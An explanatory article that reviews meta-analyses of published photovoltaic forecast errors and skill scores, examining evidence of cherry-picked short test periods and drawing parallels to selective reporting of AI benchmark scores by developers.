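# Detecting selective reporting in AI benchmark scores: what the meta-analysis of photovoltaic forecast errors can and cannot lend

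## What is selective reporting, and why does it leave traces in published scores?

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish by how good they look. The problem is best known from medicine, where a drug can seem to work because the trials in which it failed were never published. It can arise wherever people see their results before deciding whether to publish them. In *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, Nguyen and Müsgens (2021) collected published errors from forecasts of photovoltaic (PV, or solar panel) output and found signs that some forecasters report the days on which their models did best. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also choose which of their own models' scores to publish, so the same kind of analysis might work there too.

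### Solar forecast errors and benchmark scores

A solar plant's output rises and falls with the clouds, and grid operators have to plan around it. Good forecasts make the supply more reliable and save money, for instance on starting up other power stations. Forecasters therefore build models that predict a plant's output for each coming hour or part of an hour. They score the finished model by comparing its predictions with the plant's actual output on a set of data called the test set.

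The forecast error summarizes the gaps between predicted and actual output in one number. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction. The root mean square error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. To compare plants of different sizes, forecasters divide the result by the plant's average output or by its installed capacity, and the two can give very different percentages. A gap of 10 megawatts is 10% of the capacity of a 100-megawatt plant, but 50% of its average output if that average is 20 megawatts.

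A forecast error of 10% means little unless you compare it with another forecast's error for the same plant. The usual baseline is persistence, the naive forecast that a plant's output at any hour tomorrow will match its output at the same hour today. Nguyen and Müsgens observe that researchers who propose a new model usually claim that it outperforms persistence and a range of other models.

AI benchmarks serve the same purpose. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric for scoring a model's answers. The score is often the percentage of tasks the model gets right, so here a higher number is better. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement included a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3%, against 69.2%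 for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT 5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Newer models have since made that comparison out of date, but this way of presenting results is standard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that benchmark scores now influence decisions about deployment, investment, marketing and policy.

### Where selection happens

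Publication bias occurs when selection removes a whole study from view. For example, a laboratory can train a forecasting model, find that it performs worse than a persistence forecast, and either write no paper or write one that no journal accepts.

A published study may leave out some of the outcomes its researchers measured. *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews* calls this outcome reporting bias. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found it in papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid mechanics. Some of those papers gave the running time for certain equations and omitted it for others. In medicine, outcomes that reach statistical significance, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, have 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully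 reported, according to earlier research cited in *How Much Participant Outcome Data Is Missing from Sight*.

Cherry-picking means choosing test conditions or results that flatter a model, deliberately or not. The choice might be the week used to test a solar forecast, or the dataset, prompt or run reported for a machine-learning model. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a standard collection of datasets for classifying time series. As a deliberate example, it claims to improve a standard method by discarding the first quarter of every series. The change made results worse across the full archive, but the altered method beat the original on all twenty datasets chosen for display. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether a researcher chose a subset fairly, without first seeing the results.

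Developers of AI models can also select among runs of one model, or among versions of it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Testing many variants and releasing the best is sensible engineering, but publishing the same score that was used to choose the best is a problem, because that score may have been the highest partly by luck. To show how much luck can matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other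 models ranked between them.

None of this requires cheating. McGreivy and Hakim attribute much of the bias in their field to researchers' freedom to decide what to test, report and emphasise, combined with a general preference for positive results. When researchers make these decisions after seeing the numbers, they tend to choose the more flattering option each time, and the effects add up. Suppose a forecaster scores a model on a week in March, gets a poor result, looks for a cause and finds a faulty sensor. Moving the test to April is then reasonable, but the forecaster would never have checked the sensor if the March score had been good. Incentives can add to the bias, since prestigious venues are more likely to accept a paper with a good result and other researchers are more likely to cite it. That produces publication bias even if every author reports everything.

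### Standard error and the best of several tries

How much selection can improve a number depends on how much it varies by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an average of n independent measurements, each with standard deviation s (the usual measure of spread), the standard error is s/√n, so taking four times as many measurements halves it.

The same rule applies to a benchmark if we treat its questions as a random draw from all the questions its designers might have asked. For pass-or-fail tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate p on n questions as √(p(1−p)/n). That is about 3 percentage points on a coding benchmark of 164 questions and about 0.7 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000. Both figures assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same text, a model that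 misreads the text will tend to miss them all, so the benchmark provides less information than its length suggests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error three times as large after allowing for this.

Now let someone obtain k results and publish only the best. This is best-of-k selection. If the results are independent and roughly follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, the best of them will on average beat the mean by c_k × s, where c_k is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. The probability that all k draws fall below some value x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and averaging over that distribution gives

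c_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx,

with φ the bell curve itself and the integral running over all values of x. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) sets out the general version. A table from the University of Washington lists the results: 0.56 for two tries, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The returns diminish quickly. Even a hundred tries bring only 2.51, by the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

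In an invented example, a solar model has daily errors that average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5% from day to day. Its developer tests it on ten separate days and publishes the best one, so the expected published error is 10 − 1.54 × 5, or about 2.3%. A second developer makes the same kind of selection with the same model, but tests it over ten separate full years and publishes the best year. A yearly average has a standard error of only 5/√365, or about 0.26%, so the expected published error is about 9.6%.

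| Length of each test | Standard error of the average | Expected best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 7 days | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| 30 days | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 365 days | 0.26% | 9.6% |

The example makes two simplifications. It uses a bell curve, which with these values would occasionally produce errors below zero, though real errors cannot be negative. More importantly, it treats the days as independent, while in real weather cloudy days tend to follow cloudy days. A year therefore holds less information than 365 independent draws, much as DROP holds less than its 9,622 questions suggest. If a year were worth only 50 independent days, the best of ten years would show an average error of about 8.9%. The gap between short and long tests would narrow a little but remain very large.

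The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, with the sign reversed. Take ten model variants that would each pass 85% of tasks in the long run. If their scores varied independently, the best score would on average exceed 85% by about 4.3 points on a benchmark of 164 questions and 0.8 points on one of 5,000. But all ten variants answer the same questions, so an easy set raises their scores together without creating differences to select from. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

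It is hard to say what value ρ takes in practice. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured it in a family of closely related models. They got 0.46 when they treated individual questions as randomly drawn, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the two benchmarks. These correlations reduce the 4.3-point gain to about 3.2 and 1.2 points, respectively. The formula for independent tries is therefore best read as an upper estimate when the tries are closely related models on one benchmark.

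### Why selection leaves a trace

A reader cannot tell from a single published error of 2.3% whether the model is excellent or the test day was lucky. In a large collection of published errors, selection leaves a trace if it can change some results more than others. In the invented example, if every author published a test chosen in advance, errors from one-day tests would scatter widely around 10% and errors from one-year tests would cluster tightly around 10%. If every author instead published the best of ten tests, the published errors would be much lower for one-day tests than for one-year tests.

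Public leaderboards are a real example of the same mechanism, even if nobody withheld anything. Anyone who reads off the top score is picking the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates that score by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and re-ranking the models each time. The inflation was 3.07 and 3.86 percentage points on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, and about 0.1 points on one with 988 tasks.

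The number of tasks is only part of the explanation. Two customer-service benchmarks in the study each had 114 tasks and seven models, but the top score was 2.2 points too high on one and only 0.2 points too high on the other. On the second benchmark, the leading model passed 98% of the tasks and was clearly ahead of the other models, so chance could have little effect on the result. How much selection can inflate a score depends on how noisy the scores are and how close the models are, as well as on how many tries someone had.

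Comparing published results cannot reveal selective reporting that biases them all equally. If all forecasters published the best of ten one-year tests, for example, every published error would be about 0.4 points too low. Finding no trace of selective reporting is therefore weak evidence that reporting was honest. This limitation applies to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they do not report and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting.

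Looking for a trace takes many results and a way of comparing them. Meta-analysis is the statistical analysis of results collected from many studies. In medicine its usual product is an average, such as the effect of a drug across all its trials, and selective reporting is a threat to it: as Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, warn, outcomes that trials leave out can bias the conclusion of the whole review. Meta-regression asks a different question of the same collection, namely why the results differ. Each data point is a reported result, and the predictors are features of the study it came from. For solar forecasts a simple version would be

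reported error = β₀ + β₁ × (test-set length) + β₂ × (hours ahead) + … + residual,

where test-set length is the number of days on which the author scored the forecast. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the reported error changes with each extra day of testing, among forecasts that are alike in the other listed features. Unselected reporting in the invented example would make it zero, and best-of-ten selection would make it positive.

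In that example, a straight line fits the published error poorly when plotted against the number of days, because most of the rise comes within the first month. Plotted against the standard error, the relation is exactly straight. The expected published error is 10% minus 1.54 times the standard error, and the slope depends on how many tries each author had. Several formal tests for publication bias check for such a slope.

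Nguyen and Müsgens used test-set length in days and controlled for forecast horizon, year of publication, model type and the number of data-processing techniques. A regression can adjust only for recorded features. If short tests also tend to fall in steadier weather, and the data don't include the weather, β₁ will reflect that difference along with any selection.

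## How was the photovoltaic error database built, and what did it show?

By 2021 researchers had published at least 13 reviews of PV output forecasting. Most summarised individual studies in prose, and none analysed the reported errors statistically. The reviews claimed that machine learning and hybrid models forecast best, that errors have fallen over the years, and that errors grow as forecasters look further ahead. In *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, Nguyen and Müsgens collected published errors to test these claims.

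Their hypothesis about test sets is the one that matters for selective reporting. They expected longer tests to show larger errors, partly because the weather varies more over a year than over a week, and partly because a short test lets a researcher pick the days on which a model did best.

Nguyen and Müsgens, of the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus, presented the study as a conference paper in 2021, posted a preprint that November and published the final article in *Applied Energy* in October 2022. The preprint uses errors from 66 papers, but Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) give the article's total as 69 in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, so they evidently changed the database before publication.

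### From 180 papers to 1,136 errors

Nguyen and Müsgens searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "PV output forecast" and "PV power generation prediction", combined with terms for the forecast horizon ("hour-ahead", "day-ahead"). They then repeated the search with the names of methods, from "autoregression" to "artificial neural networks". They kept results with "PV output forecast" or an equivalent term in the title or abstract, which gave them 180 papers published between 2007 and 2020.

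Nguyen and Müsgens read all 180 papers and excluded most of them. A paper had to state its forecast horizon (how far ahead it forecasts), its resolution (the length of each forecast time step), its test set and its method of calculating the error. Many papers left out some of these details, and some did not make clear whether they were forecasting hours or whole days. Nguyen and Müsgens also dropped forecasts more than about two days ahead, because there were too few to analyse, and forecasts of daily averages, because these are easier than forecasts of each hour. A paper also had to report one of three common error metrics in normalised form, or give enough information to calculate it.

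These rules respond to Blaga and colleagues' earlier statistical review of sunlight forecasts (2019). In the conference paper, Nguyen and Müsgens argue that such reviews should keep daily and hourly forecasts apart and not assume missing details. A wrong guess about how a study normalised its errors can change the numbers several-fold.

Only 66 papers met the inclusion rules, and papers that describe their tests clearly were more likely to qualify. If forecasters who select their results also tend to describe their tests vaguely, the database would understate selective reporting, but it contains no information about whether they do.

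Each entry in the database is the average error that a paper reports for one model. Papers often compare several models, or one model at several sites and horizons, so the 66 papers yielded 1,136 entries, about 17 each. Nguyen and Müsgens recorded at least 21 variables for each entry, including the error and its metric, the year of publication, the country and region, the type of model, the horizon, the resolution, the length of the test set and the data-processing techniques used. They classified horizons as intra-hour (up to an hour ahead), intra-day (one to six hours) or day-ahead (more than six hours).

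The entries cover 17 countries, and machine-learning and hybrid models account for 81% of the entries. The average error is 9.2% and the median is 8.0%, but errors range from almost zero to just over 100%. Test sets range from one day to two years, with a median of 90 days. About a third of the reported errors (389 of 1,136) come from tests of at least a year.

### What an error of 10% means

Nguyen and Müsgens counted at least 18 error metrics in the literature and kept three families. Write pᵢ for the plant's actual output at time step i, p̂ᵢ for the forecast and N for the number of time steps. Then

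NRMSE = 100 × √[(1/N) Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²] / R,

NMAE = 100 × [(1/N) Σ|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|] / R,

MAPE = 100 × (1/N) Σ|(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ) / pᵢ|.

NRMSE and NMAE are the root mean square error and the mean absolute error, each divided by a reference quantity R, which is either the plant's average output or its installed capacity (or peak output). MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each forecast error by the actual output at that moment, though some papers divide by capacity instead. A few forecasters rescale all their data to a range such as 0 to 1 and calculate the error from the rescaled values. Three families of error metric and three ways of normalising give nine metrics, five of which account for 89% of the entries.

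An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A plant with a capacity of 100 megawatts produces 10, 40, 60 and 10 megawatts in four successive hours, an average of 30. The forecasts were 15, 30, 70 and 15 megawatts. The absolute errors are 5, 10, 10 and 5 megawatts, with a mean of 7.5 and a root mean square of 7.9.

| Metric | Relative to actual output | Relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|
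| NMAE | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| NRMSE | 26.4% | 7.9% |
| MAPE | 35.4% | 7.5% |

All six numbers describe the same forecast. The capacity versions of NMAE and MAPE agree because they are the same formula under two names.

Counting night hours can also lower the reported error. Suppose the forecaster includes four hours of darkness, when both the forecast and the output are zero. The NMAE relative to capacity drops from 7.5% to 3.75%. The NMAE relative to average output stays at 25%, because the average gap and the average output both halve. None of the 21 variables listed in the preprint records whether a study included night hours.

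### The regression

To separate the influences on the error, Nguyen and Müsgens fitted a linear regression by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that make the squared gaps between fitted and reported errors as small as possible in total. Written out, their main equation is

E = β₀ + β₁TL + (β₂H₁ + β₃H₂ + β₄H₃) + β₅Y + β₆N + (β₇M₁ + … + β₁₂M₆) + ε.

Its terms are as follows:

- E is the reported error in per cent, with all nine metrics pooled.
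- TL is the test-set length in days.
- The H terms are indicators for the forecast horizon, equal to 1 if the forecast belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Intra-hour forecasts serve as the baseline, and the other two coefficients measure the difference from them.
- Y is the year of publication.
- N is the number of data-processing techniques that the model uses, from zero to four. (In the error formulas above, N was the number of time steps.)
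- The M terms are indicators for the type of model. The baseline is the classical model, which extrapolates from past output with standard time-series statistics.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The constant β₀ is large, about 1,665%, because it is the fitted error for the year 0. The negative coefficient on Y brings the fitted values down to a normal size by the 2010s.

The regression does not include the error metric as an explanatory variable, although the database records it. It therefore treats the 7.5% and the 25% in the example above as different levels of accuracy. If studies with short tests also tended to divide by capacity, β₁ would include some of the metric's effect.

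Nguyen and Müsgens ran the regression on the whole database and again on the 389 entries with test sets covering at least a year. The table gives the main coefficients in percentage points, with an asterisk where a value that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Predictor | All test sets | Test sets of a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra day of testing | +0.009* | +0.010* |
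| Each later year of publication | −0.82* | −0.79* |
| Each extra data-processing technique | −0.32 | −1.23* |
| Intra-day instead of intra-hour | +1.42 | +3.45* |
| Day-ahead instead of intra-hour | +0.41 | +6.15* |
| Hybrid instead of classical model | −2.50* | −3.51* |
| Machine learning instead of classical model | +0.45 | +2.03 |
| Physical instead of classical model | +7.66* | −1.71 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.153 | 0.354 |

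Physical models calculate output from weather data and the physics of the panels. Hybrid models feed the output of a physical model into a statistical one, or the reverse, and they had the lowest errors relative to classical models in both columns. Machine-learning models showed no advantage over classical ones, although several of the earlier reviews had claimed they did.

### Errors rise with the length of the test

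The coefficient on test-set length is small because it is measured per day. Over a year, 0.009 points per day adds up to about 3.3 percentage points, and 0.010 to about 3.7. These are large differences in a database with an average error of 9.2%. In the conference paper, which classifies the models slightly differently, the coefficient for the whole database was 0.008, or 2.9 points per year.

The two estimates compare different things. In the whole database, most of the variation is between short tests and tests of a year or more. The long tests run from one to two years, so the coefficient of 0.010 in that group means that two-year tests had errors about 3.7 points higher than otherwise similar one-year tests. Lucky test periods can hardly explain that difference, because in the invented example from the previous section, choosing the best of ten periods would create a gap of only about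 0.1 points between one-year and two-year tests. Most of the slope among long tests probably comes from other differences between the studies.

The relation also differs by type of model. Nguyen and Müsgens split the long-test group, which covers tests of at least a year, and found a coefficient of 0.022 for classical models, based on only 27 entries, and 0.007 for models that combine several methods, based on 113. For machine-learning models, the largest group with 222 entries, the coefficient was 0.003 with an equally large standard error, so it is indistinguishable from zero. They leave this group out when they summarize the coefficients in the preprint as highly significant and between 0.007 and 0.022. The omission matters for applying the result to AI, though it does not concern the short tests, where cherry-picking would be easiest.

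### Why long tests explain more

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in errors that the regression explains, with a small penalty for each predictor. It rose from 0.15 to 0.35 when Nguyen and Müsgens kept only the long tests. They say this supports testing over at least a year, because the features of a model and its task then explain its error much better.

The rise is real, but it is not by itself evidence of selection. The standard deviation of the errors in the whole database is 9.77 points, which corresponds to a variance of about 95. The regression explains about 15 of this and leaves 81 unexplained. For the long tests, the same calculation from the published residuals gives about 18 explained and 33 unexplained. The explained variance hardly changed, so most of the rise came from a drop in unexplained variance. Short tests would scatter more than long ones even without selective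 reporting.

The individual coefficients are better evidence that short tests distort comparisons. Forecasting tomorrow's output should be much harder than forecasting the next hour's. In the whole database, day-ahead forecasts had errors only 0.4 points higher than intra-hour forecasts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the long tests, the difference was 6.1 points.

Excluding short tests can also change how models rank. In the conference paper's example of day-ahead forecasts, machine-learning models had an average NRMSE, relative to average output, of 17.5% across all test lengths, not far from the 12% for ensembles of hybrid models. When Nguyen and Müsgens kept only tests of at least a year, the machine-learning average doubled to 35%, while classical models averaged 19–20% and hybrids 15–17%. The advantage of the more complex combined models over individual ones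 also shrank, from as much as 72% to between 9% and 24%. These averages come from different sets of studies, since nobody retested the same models for longer, but they show that pooling all published errors could lead to the wrong conclusion about which kind of model to use.

### The one-day tests

As their check on the cherry-picking hypothesis, Nguyen and Müsgens present a simpler comparison between errors from one-day test sets and all other errors. The average error was 2.7% for the one-day tests and about 10% for the rest. Since the overall average was 9.2%, roughly a tenth of the entries must come from one-day tests.

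This gap of about 7 points is much wider than the regression predicts. The other tests lasted around 240 days on average, which at 0.009 points per day implies a difference of only about 2 points. The comparison does not adjust for horizon, year or type of model, which may account for some of the discrepancy. But a straight line would also miss a sharp rise between one day and a few weeks, where best-of-k selection should have most of its effect.

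In the preprint, Nguyen and Müsgens add that the gap can reach a factor of 641, but this figure is a poor guide to the typical gap. According to a note in the conference paper, it applies to a single metric, the NRMSE relative to average output, for which the one-day tests had an average error of 0.03%. The other tests must then have averaged about 19%. For a plant with an average output of 20 megawatts, an error of 0.03% is 6 kilowatts, roughly the output of a solar installation on a family house. Dividing almost any other error by a value so close to zero gives a very large ratio. Errors relative to capacity are a more useful guide. For these, the other tests had averages 5 to 10 times as high as the one-day tests.

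A preference for metrics that give low numbers can't be the only reason one-day tests have lower errors. The ratio for all metrics together is just under 4, and it is larger within each of the three metrics for which the conference paper gives a figure. Nguyen and Müsgens also found lower errors for one-day tests in every group of models and at every horizon they compared.

### How far the authors go

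In the preprint, Nguyen and Müsgens say that the one-day results imply "the possibility of 'cherry picking' in reporting errors", and they also describe it as a possibility in the journal article's highlights. The abstracts of both versions are slightly stronger and mention "some evidence". They do not identify a paper whose authors tested a model on several days and withheld the worse results. Their caution is appropriate because steadier weather could also explain the lower errors in short tests.

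Their analysis compares studies by the length of their test sets. The preprint and its supplement contain no funnel plot, the graph of results against their precision that medical researchers use to look for publication bias, and no formal test based on standard errors. The variables listed in the supplement would not directly support such a test, because they do not include a standard error for each reported forecast error. Test-set length is only an imperfect substitute for standard errors, since some sites have more variable weather than others.

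The journal abstract repeats the preprint's main results on test length, horizon and hybrid models, but a secondary result changed. In a second regression, Nguyen and Müsgens replaced the number of data-processing techniques with a separate indicator for each technique. In the preprint, the most helpful techniques were rescaling the data, resampling it and adding numerical weather predictions. The wavelet transform, which splits the data into slow and fast fluctuations, had no clear effect. Models that used the clear-sky index, which relates measured sunlight to what a cloudless sky would deliver, had errors 3.2 points higher. The journal abstract, however, lists both the wavelet transform and the clear-sky index among the most effective techniques.

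The abstract does not explain the reversal, but the reversal suggests that some coefficients in this kind of regression are sensitive to modest changes in the data or the model. The preprint's figures of 0.009 and 0.010 should therefore not be quoted as the journal's. Nguyen and Müsgens have published the preprint's database and code, so others can check how much the results depend on particular papers.

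### A year of testing and a common benchmark

Nguyen and Müsgens recommend that every forecaster test on at least one year of data. A full year includes all the seasons, so a model cannot benefit from an easy summer month. Forecasters also have much less to gain from choosing the test period. *Forecasting Solar PV*, their 2025 workshop abstract based on a larger set of 5,823 reported results, again warns of cherry-picking and calls for at least a year of test data.

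They also propose building a common benchmark in three steps. First, forecasters would agree on a standard set of metrics, including at least the mean absolute error and the root mean square error, with fixed rules for normalising them. A committee would then release at least two standard datasets for training and testing. Plant owners could later contribute more, and would have an incentive to do so because researchers around the world would then work on forecasts for their plants for free. Finally, leading researchers and companies would open the benchmark to everyone, starting with competitions and moving on to quarterly or annual rankings.

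With a common test set, forecasters could no longer choose the days, the site or the denominator for their error scores, and nobody would need a regression to compare their models. They could still try many versions of a model on the same data and submit only the best. Common benchmarks have not removed this problem in AI.

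## Does the photovoltaic evidence show cherry-picking, or only easier test days?

Cherry-picking and easier test days probably both contribute, but the published analyses cannot show how much each does. Low errors on short tests could also come from a misplaced decimal point or a handful of unusual papers. Nguyen and Müsgens later ran a similar analysis on a measure that compares each forecast with a simple reference forecast for the same days, which rules out some of the explanations other than cherry-picking. The results fit cherry-picking for forecasts up to about six hours ahead, but not for day-ahead forecasts.

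### Steady days and single seasons

Over a few days, the weather can affect forecast errors far more than the choice of model does. In *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting*, Eriksen, Nygård and colleagues (2026) tested three models that use photographs of the sky to predict sunlight at a site in Norway up to 15 minutes ahead. Over seven test days, the models' root mean square errors averaged 87.0, 87.8 and 90.3 watts per square metre. Errors ranged from 10 to 75 watts per square metre on the four steady days and from 30 to 210 on the three changeable days.

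A steady day can be cloudy, because an even layer of cloud also makes sunlight predictable. Three of the four steady days in Norway were cloudy all day. Clear days still tend to be easy to forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, includes a hybrid model that predicts a PV plant's output especially well on sunny days.

Easy days can explain the low errors in short tests only if something makes those tests fall on easy days more often than chance would. If forecasters drew their test days at random from the whole year, some would get easy days and others hard ones, and one-day tests would have the same mean absolute error, on average, as long tests.

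The root mean square error is an exception, because it produces a small gap between short and long tests even when the days are chosen at random. If one day has an error of 20 watts and another has an error of 120, two one-day tests average 70 watts, but a single test covering both days gives √((20² + 120²)/2), or about 86 watts, because squaring gives the bad day more weight. This could explain some of the difference between short and long tests, but not the nearly fourfold gap that Nguyen and Müsgens found between one-day tests and the rest.

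The season in which a short test runs could lower its measured error. The median test in the first database lasted 90 days, about one season. In central Vietnam, according to the solar data company Solargis, the weather is more stable from January to August, and forecasts are most uncertain in October and November. A three-month test there would show lower errors in spring than in autumn. Part-year tests are still in use. *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence* (2026) lists among its limitations that its evaluation runs from mid-July to mid-November. But seasons would lower the average error of short tests only if forecasters tested more often in the easy months, perhaps because they install their instruments in summer.

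The forecast horizon could also explain why shorter tests show smaller errors. Eriksen and colleagues recorded data every ten seconds, and they point out that this volume makes it hard to include several years. Researchers who forecast only minutes ahead therefore have a practical reason to use short tests, and their errors also tend to be small because little changes in a few minutes. The regression in *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* puts all horizons up to an hour in one class, so it cannot adjust for the difference between a forecast one minute ahead and one an hour ahead.

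A forecaster who chooses an easy, cloudless day because it will make the model look good is cherry-picking, even if they never test the model on another day. Eriksen and colleagues also selected their seven test days, but they plotted them against 465 other days from the same site to show that the seven covered the usual range of weather. Most entries in a database of published errors lack such a comparison.

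### The 0.03% average

The 641-fold gap comes from a group of one-day tests with an average error of only 0.03%. The Norwegian results give a rough idea of whether such a small error is believable. The lowest error there was about 10 watts per square metre, for forecasts made on steady days and at most 15 minutes ahead. That is about 1% of full midday sun, which delivers roughly 1,000 watts per square metre. Dividing by the average over a day, which is far lower, would give a larger percentage, but even 1% is more than 30 times 0.03%.

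A mix-up of units is a plausible cause. If a paper gave an error as the fraction 0.03, meaning 3%, and someone read it as 0.03%, the recorded value would be a hundred times too small. Correcting it to 3% would shrink the gap from a factor of 641 to about 6.4, within the range of 5 to 10 for errors relative to capacity. This is a guess, and confirming it would require checking the original papers. It would make sense to check the smallest values first, since the database also contains at least one error that rounds to 0.00%.

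Such a mistake would not remove the main result. Even if nearly all one-day entries used this metric, correcting 0.03% to 3% would raise the overall one-day average of 2.7% by less than 2.97 points. The average would still be below 6%, compared with about 10% for the other tests.

### Many entries from few papers

About 110 of the 1,136 entries come from one-day tests. At the database's average of 17 entries per paper, they would come from only six or seven papers. If two or three of those papers studied an easy site, or shared an unusual way of calculating errors, they could lower the average error for one-day tests.

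The preprint does not mention any allowance for this in the regression. Ordinary least squares treats 17 entries from one paper as 17 independent pieces of evidence. But models in the same paper usually share a site, a test period and an error formula, so the extra entries add little information about test length. When a predictor has the same value throughout each paper, the usual correction multiplies its standard error by about

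√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of entries per paper and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two errors from the same paper. Nobody has published ρ for this database. If it were 0.5, the standard errors would need to be about three times as large.

For the whole database, the coefficient on test-set length is 0.009 with a standard error of 0.001. After the correction, it would still be about three times its standard error, above the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. For tests of at least a year, the coefficient is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002, and the correction would leave it at 1.7 times its standard error, below that threshold. The overall relation between test length and error is therefore fairly robust to this problem, but the relation among long tests may not be.

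Pooling nine error metrics without adjusting for them may also have changed the size of the gap, but it cannot explain the whole gap. A better regression would use the logarithm of the error and include an indicator for each metric. For a given plant, dividing by capacity instead of average output multiplies every error by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, that is a constant shift, which the indicators could largely absorb. Anyone could run this regression on the public database.

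### Comparing each forecast with a reference

The skill score deals with several of these problems at once. It is

S = 1 − RMSE_model / RMSE_reference,

where both root mean square errors cover the same period. A score of 0 means that the model is no better than the reference, 1 (or 100%) means a perfect forecast, and a negative score means that the reference did better.

If a model has an error of 10% on an ordinary day and the reference has 12.5%, the skill score is 20%. On an easy day, both errors might fall to a quarter of that, 2.5% and about 3.1%, and the skill score would still be 20%. But if the model had a lucky day in ordinary weather, with an error of 8% against the reference's 12.5%, its skill score would rise to 36%. Dividing by the reference error therefore removes the effect of easy days but not of luck. It also removes the effect of choosing capacity or average output as the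 denominator, since both errors use the same one, and the effect of including night hours, which reduce both errors by the same factor.

In practice the cancellation is incomplete. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says only that the reference absorbs much of the difference between sites and climates. Steady weather helps the reference most, because a persistence forecast is nearly perfect when nothing changes. Eriksen and colleagues' models mostly had skill scores below zero on the four steady days in Norway, and their best scores, of up to 13%, came on changeable days.

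Skill scores can distinguish the two explanations. Short tests should have low errors either way, but their skill scores should be low if the tests merely tend to fall on steadier days, and high if forecasters choose the days on which their models did unusually well.

### The skill-score study

Nguyen and Müsgens carried out this second analysis in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*. They found 1,447 potentially relevant results on Google Scholar, read 320 papers in full and kept 188, published between 2006 and 2022. Of these, 70 forecast PV output and 118 forecast sunlight. The papers supplied 4,687 skill scores, which averaged 23.9% and ranged from −95% to 96%. The median test lasted 350 days, nearly four times as long as in the first database.

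The papers used three references. Persistence repeats the most recent observation. Smart persistence holds the clear-sky index constant, so its forecast changes with the sun's position but assumes the same cloudiness. The third reference, a blend of smart persistence and the long-run average, is the hardest to beat. After adjustment for other features, skill scores against plain persistence were 11 to 52 points higher than scores against the blend, depending on the horizon. A forecaster could therefore gain far more by choosing a weak reference than by choosing an easy test week. The regressions adjust for the reference, so the choice of reference should not distort the results on test length much.

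Nguyen and Müsgens first fitted a spline regression, which allows the fitted line to bend. It is built from hinge functions of the form h(x) = max(0, x). For example, h(183 − test length) falls steadily until the test length reaches 183 days and is zero from then on. An algorithm chooses where to place the bends and which terms to multiply together, and it adds a bend only if this raises the share of variation explained by at least 0.1 percentage points. The final model explains 46% of the variation in skill scores.

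Test length appears in only one of its terms:

0.0002826 × h(345 − horizon in minutes) × h(183 − test length in days).

The table shows what this adds to the skill score, in percentage points, compared with a test of 183 days or more.

| Forecast horizon | 1-day test | 30-day test | 90-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +14.7 | +12.3 | +7.5 |
| 3 hours | +8.5 | +7.1 | +4.3 |
| 5 hours | +2.3 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
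| 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For forecasts an hour ahead, the difference between a one-day test and a half-year test is large compared with the average skill score of 23.9%. Nguyen and Müsgens plot the average relation between test length and results across the database, and describe it as strong below about 180 days and insignificant from 365 days. They connect this with their earlier advice to test for at least a year.

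Steady weather does not easily explain the high skill scores on short tests, because it should have lowered them. But simple best-of-k selection does not fit well either, because the advantage shrinks too slowly as tests get longer. If days were independent, picking the best of several 30-day tests would give only 18% of the advantage of picking the best of several single days, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the test length. In the fitted model, a 30-day test still has 84% of the one-day advantage.

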